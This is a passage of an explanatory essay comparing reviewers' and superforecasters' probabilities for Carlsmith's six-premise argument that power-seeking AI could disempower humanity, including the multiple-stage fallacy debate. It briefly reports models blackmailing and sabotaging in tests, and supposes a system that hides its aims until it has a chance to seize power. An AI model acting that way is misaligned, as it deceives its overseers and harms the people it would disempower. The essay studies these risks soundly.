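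Anthropic trained most of the blackmail and sabotage out of a model, which is roughly what we would expect if Garfinkel's argument is right. This doesn't answer Carlsmith's reply, because a system waiting for its chance would probably pass the same tests.

Garfinkel also distrusts the word "objectives". A couch potato makes plans and understands the world, but we wouldn't normally say that a delicate balance of objectives stops him from seizing power. Carlsmith answers that a superintelligent couch potato might find many kinds of power easy enough to get that they are worth taking. But he grants that people can be brilliant scientists without being power-hungry. Levinstein similarly says that humans in general aren't especially power-seeking.

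Wallace suspects that nobody will be able to build an APS system without understanding its motivations fairly well, and he is sceptical that people will use training data to teach it goals. This one view could lower the probability of both Timelines and Alignment difficulty. But if alignment turns out to be hard, he is more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the next two premises.

Thorstad's total is so low almost entirely because of two credences, 0.1% for Alignment difficulty and 0.5% for Disempowerment. He wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. Replacing just those two credences with Carlsmith's would raise his total from about one in 4.5 million to 0.7%.

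### What did the superforecasters think?

Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters very similar questions. The table shows how much each of their May 2023 medians would raise or lower Carlsmith's product.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | multiplies it by 1.2 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | multiplies it by 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | multiplies it by 1.5 |
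| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | divides it by 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | divides it by 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | divides it by 2.4 |

The first three changes double the product, and the last three divide it by about 49. So the superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous systems would be possible, wanted and hard to align, but far less likely that the remaining premises would then hold. Their 5% for Disempowerment is lower than any of the nine reviewers' estimates in the comparison above.

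Multiplying their medians for the premises gives about 0.2%, but their median overall probability was 1%. These figures can differ without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three forecasters give two premises credences of 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the forecasters' overall probabilities are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median overall probability is 9%.

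The medians don't show why the group was so optimistic about the later premises. High-impact failures and Disempowerment are mixed, so a forecaster could reach 5% by trusting governments, doubting that AI systems could overpower them, or thinking well-trained systems wouldn't try. The deadline may matter too. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% probability of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that broadly matches human abilities) by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070.

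Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the forecasters' estimates. The written arguments he had read hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust forecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

### Do six steps make the answer too low?

Several critics think Carlsmith's 5% results partly from how he divided up the argument. They call this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits a prediction into many steps, gives each a moderate probability to avoid seeming overconfident, and multiplies them into a small number. At 50% per step, six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares noticed that 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures (about 4.4%).

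Carlsmith himself had warned that people may not update enough on the earlier premises. Soares thinks the later probabilities should often be very high, because whatever made the first few steps of a surprising prediction come true may well cause the rest. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* also guessed that this was behind the disagreement, but worried that it was rude to reject a careful analysis because its conclusion seemed so wrong.

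Carlsmith's appendix tries a positive version of the argument, in which humanity survives if any one of several things goes right. Soares doesn't think this helps, because a long list of ways to survive pushes the answer up just as a long list of ways to fail pushes it down. He suggests writing survival as a chain as well. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If those have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. (He made up the numbers to illustrate the point.)

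Carlsmith replies that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. Predicting that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them requires several unlikely events, which shouldn't be treated as one. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe has at least two or three separate parts. If a common cause links the premises, he argues, it should itself be a premise, and he suggests rapid AI progress or general human incompetence as candidates. He adds that humanity might not need all three links in Soares's chain to survive.

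The reviewers' own numbers roughly indicate the size of the effect. Soares got 77% with three premises and about 69% when he quickly tried six. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is about one and a half times the product of his premise probabilities, partly to allow for this fallacy. Garfinkel later said that the 0.4% implied by his answers surprised him, and that he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. So the bias seems to be real, and it may be largest for people with low credences. But even five times Carlsmith's 5% is only 25%, far below either of Soares's estimates, and the rest of that gap comes from different views about AI and people.

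Kokotajlo suggested a check that doesn't use the six steps. He thought there was at least a 30% chance of APS systems by 2035, and that catastrophe would be about 50% likely if they came that early, because people would have had little time to prepare. Using that 50% estimate, which Carlsmith rejected, even someone who put the chance of APS systems by 2035 at only 10% would get a 5% risk of catastrophe by then, and the risk by 2070 would have to be higher.

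Lifland objects to asking only how a catastrophe might happen, because he thinks this leads readers to picture one dangerous system, or one group of them, and ask whether it would succeed. He thinks they should also ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He compares this to the way good board game players think about which positions would nearly guarantee a win. If that state of the world is hard to reach, very high credences for the later premises can be reasonable even though they feel overconfident.

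Carlsmith agreed that such a state is necessary and that he could have emphasised it more. He thought a broader focus on good futures would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI or unrelated disasters. Lifland answered that even a project limited to obvious catastrophes has to work out which situations would be stable. I think he is right, and his point is mainly about human decisions, since careful companies can't produce a stable situation if even one other company is free to do as it likes.

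### How have the credences aged?

Aschenbrenner dated his views to about July 2021. Carlsmith added the last two reviews to the public collection in October 2022 (Lifland's) and July 2023 (Levinstein's). None of the reviewers seems to have published new credences for all six premises since.

The reviewers' views on Timelines have held up worst. If we raise everyone's credence in that premise to 97% and leave their other answers alone, Aschenbrenner's total rises from 0.5% to 2% and Garfinkel's from 0.4% to 1.3%. Wallace's rises from 2% to about 17%, which would put him above Levinstein and Nanda. His 2% mostly reflected his doubts about Timelines, not a belief that APS systems would be safe. He might now change his other answers too, since developers did create today's agents largely by training them on data.

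The dispute over method continued in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Carlsmith's report "enacted a blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". In an earlier comment on *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (2025), he complained that the report gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI.

That misreads the Incentives premise, which is specifically about strong incentives to build APS systems. Other commenters pointed this out, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. One of them gave the premise a probability of 90% or perhaps 95%, with the remaining doubt mostly about whether another kind of AI would be more competitive by the time APS systems were feasible. Another offered to bet that the premise was already true, saying companies were obviously trying to build such systems. Part of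 the disagreement in 2025 was therefore still about whether the premise describes what people will try to build or which technology will serve them best.

Soares has become better known for his pessimism. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title makes the outcome depend on a human decision to build the AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) said they chose to argue against these two because the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for critics to answer. Carlsmith had tried to supply a standard argument with his six premises.

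Kokotajlo has since written detailed scenarios, first *AI 2027* and then *AI 2040*, which he discusses in a podcast interview published by Lawfare. *AI 2040* describes a plan in which the United States and China are extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race. The plan would require a great deal from governments, and Kokotajlo was among the reviewers with the least faith in how they would respond, but he can recommend it without expecting anyone to follow it.
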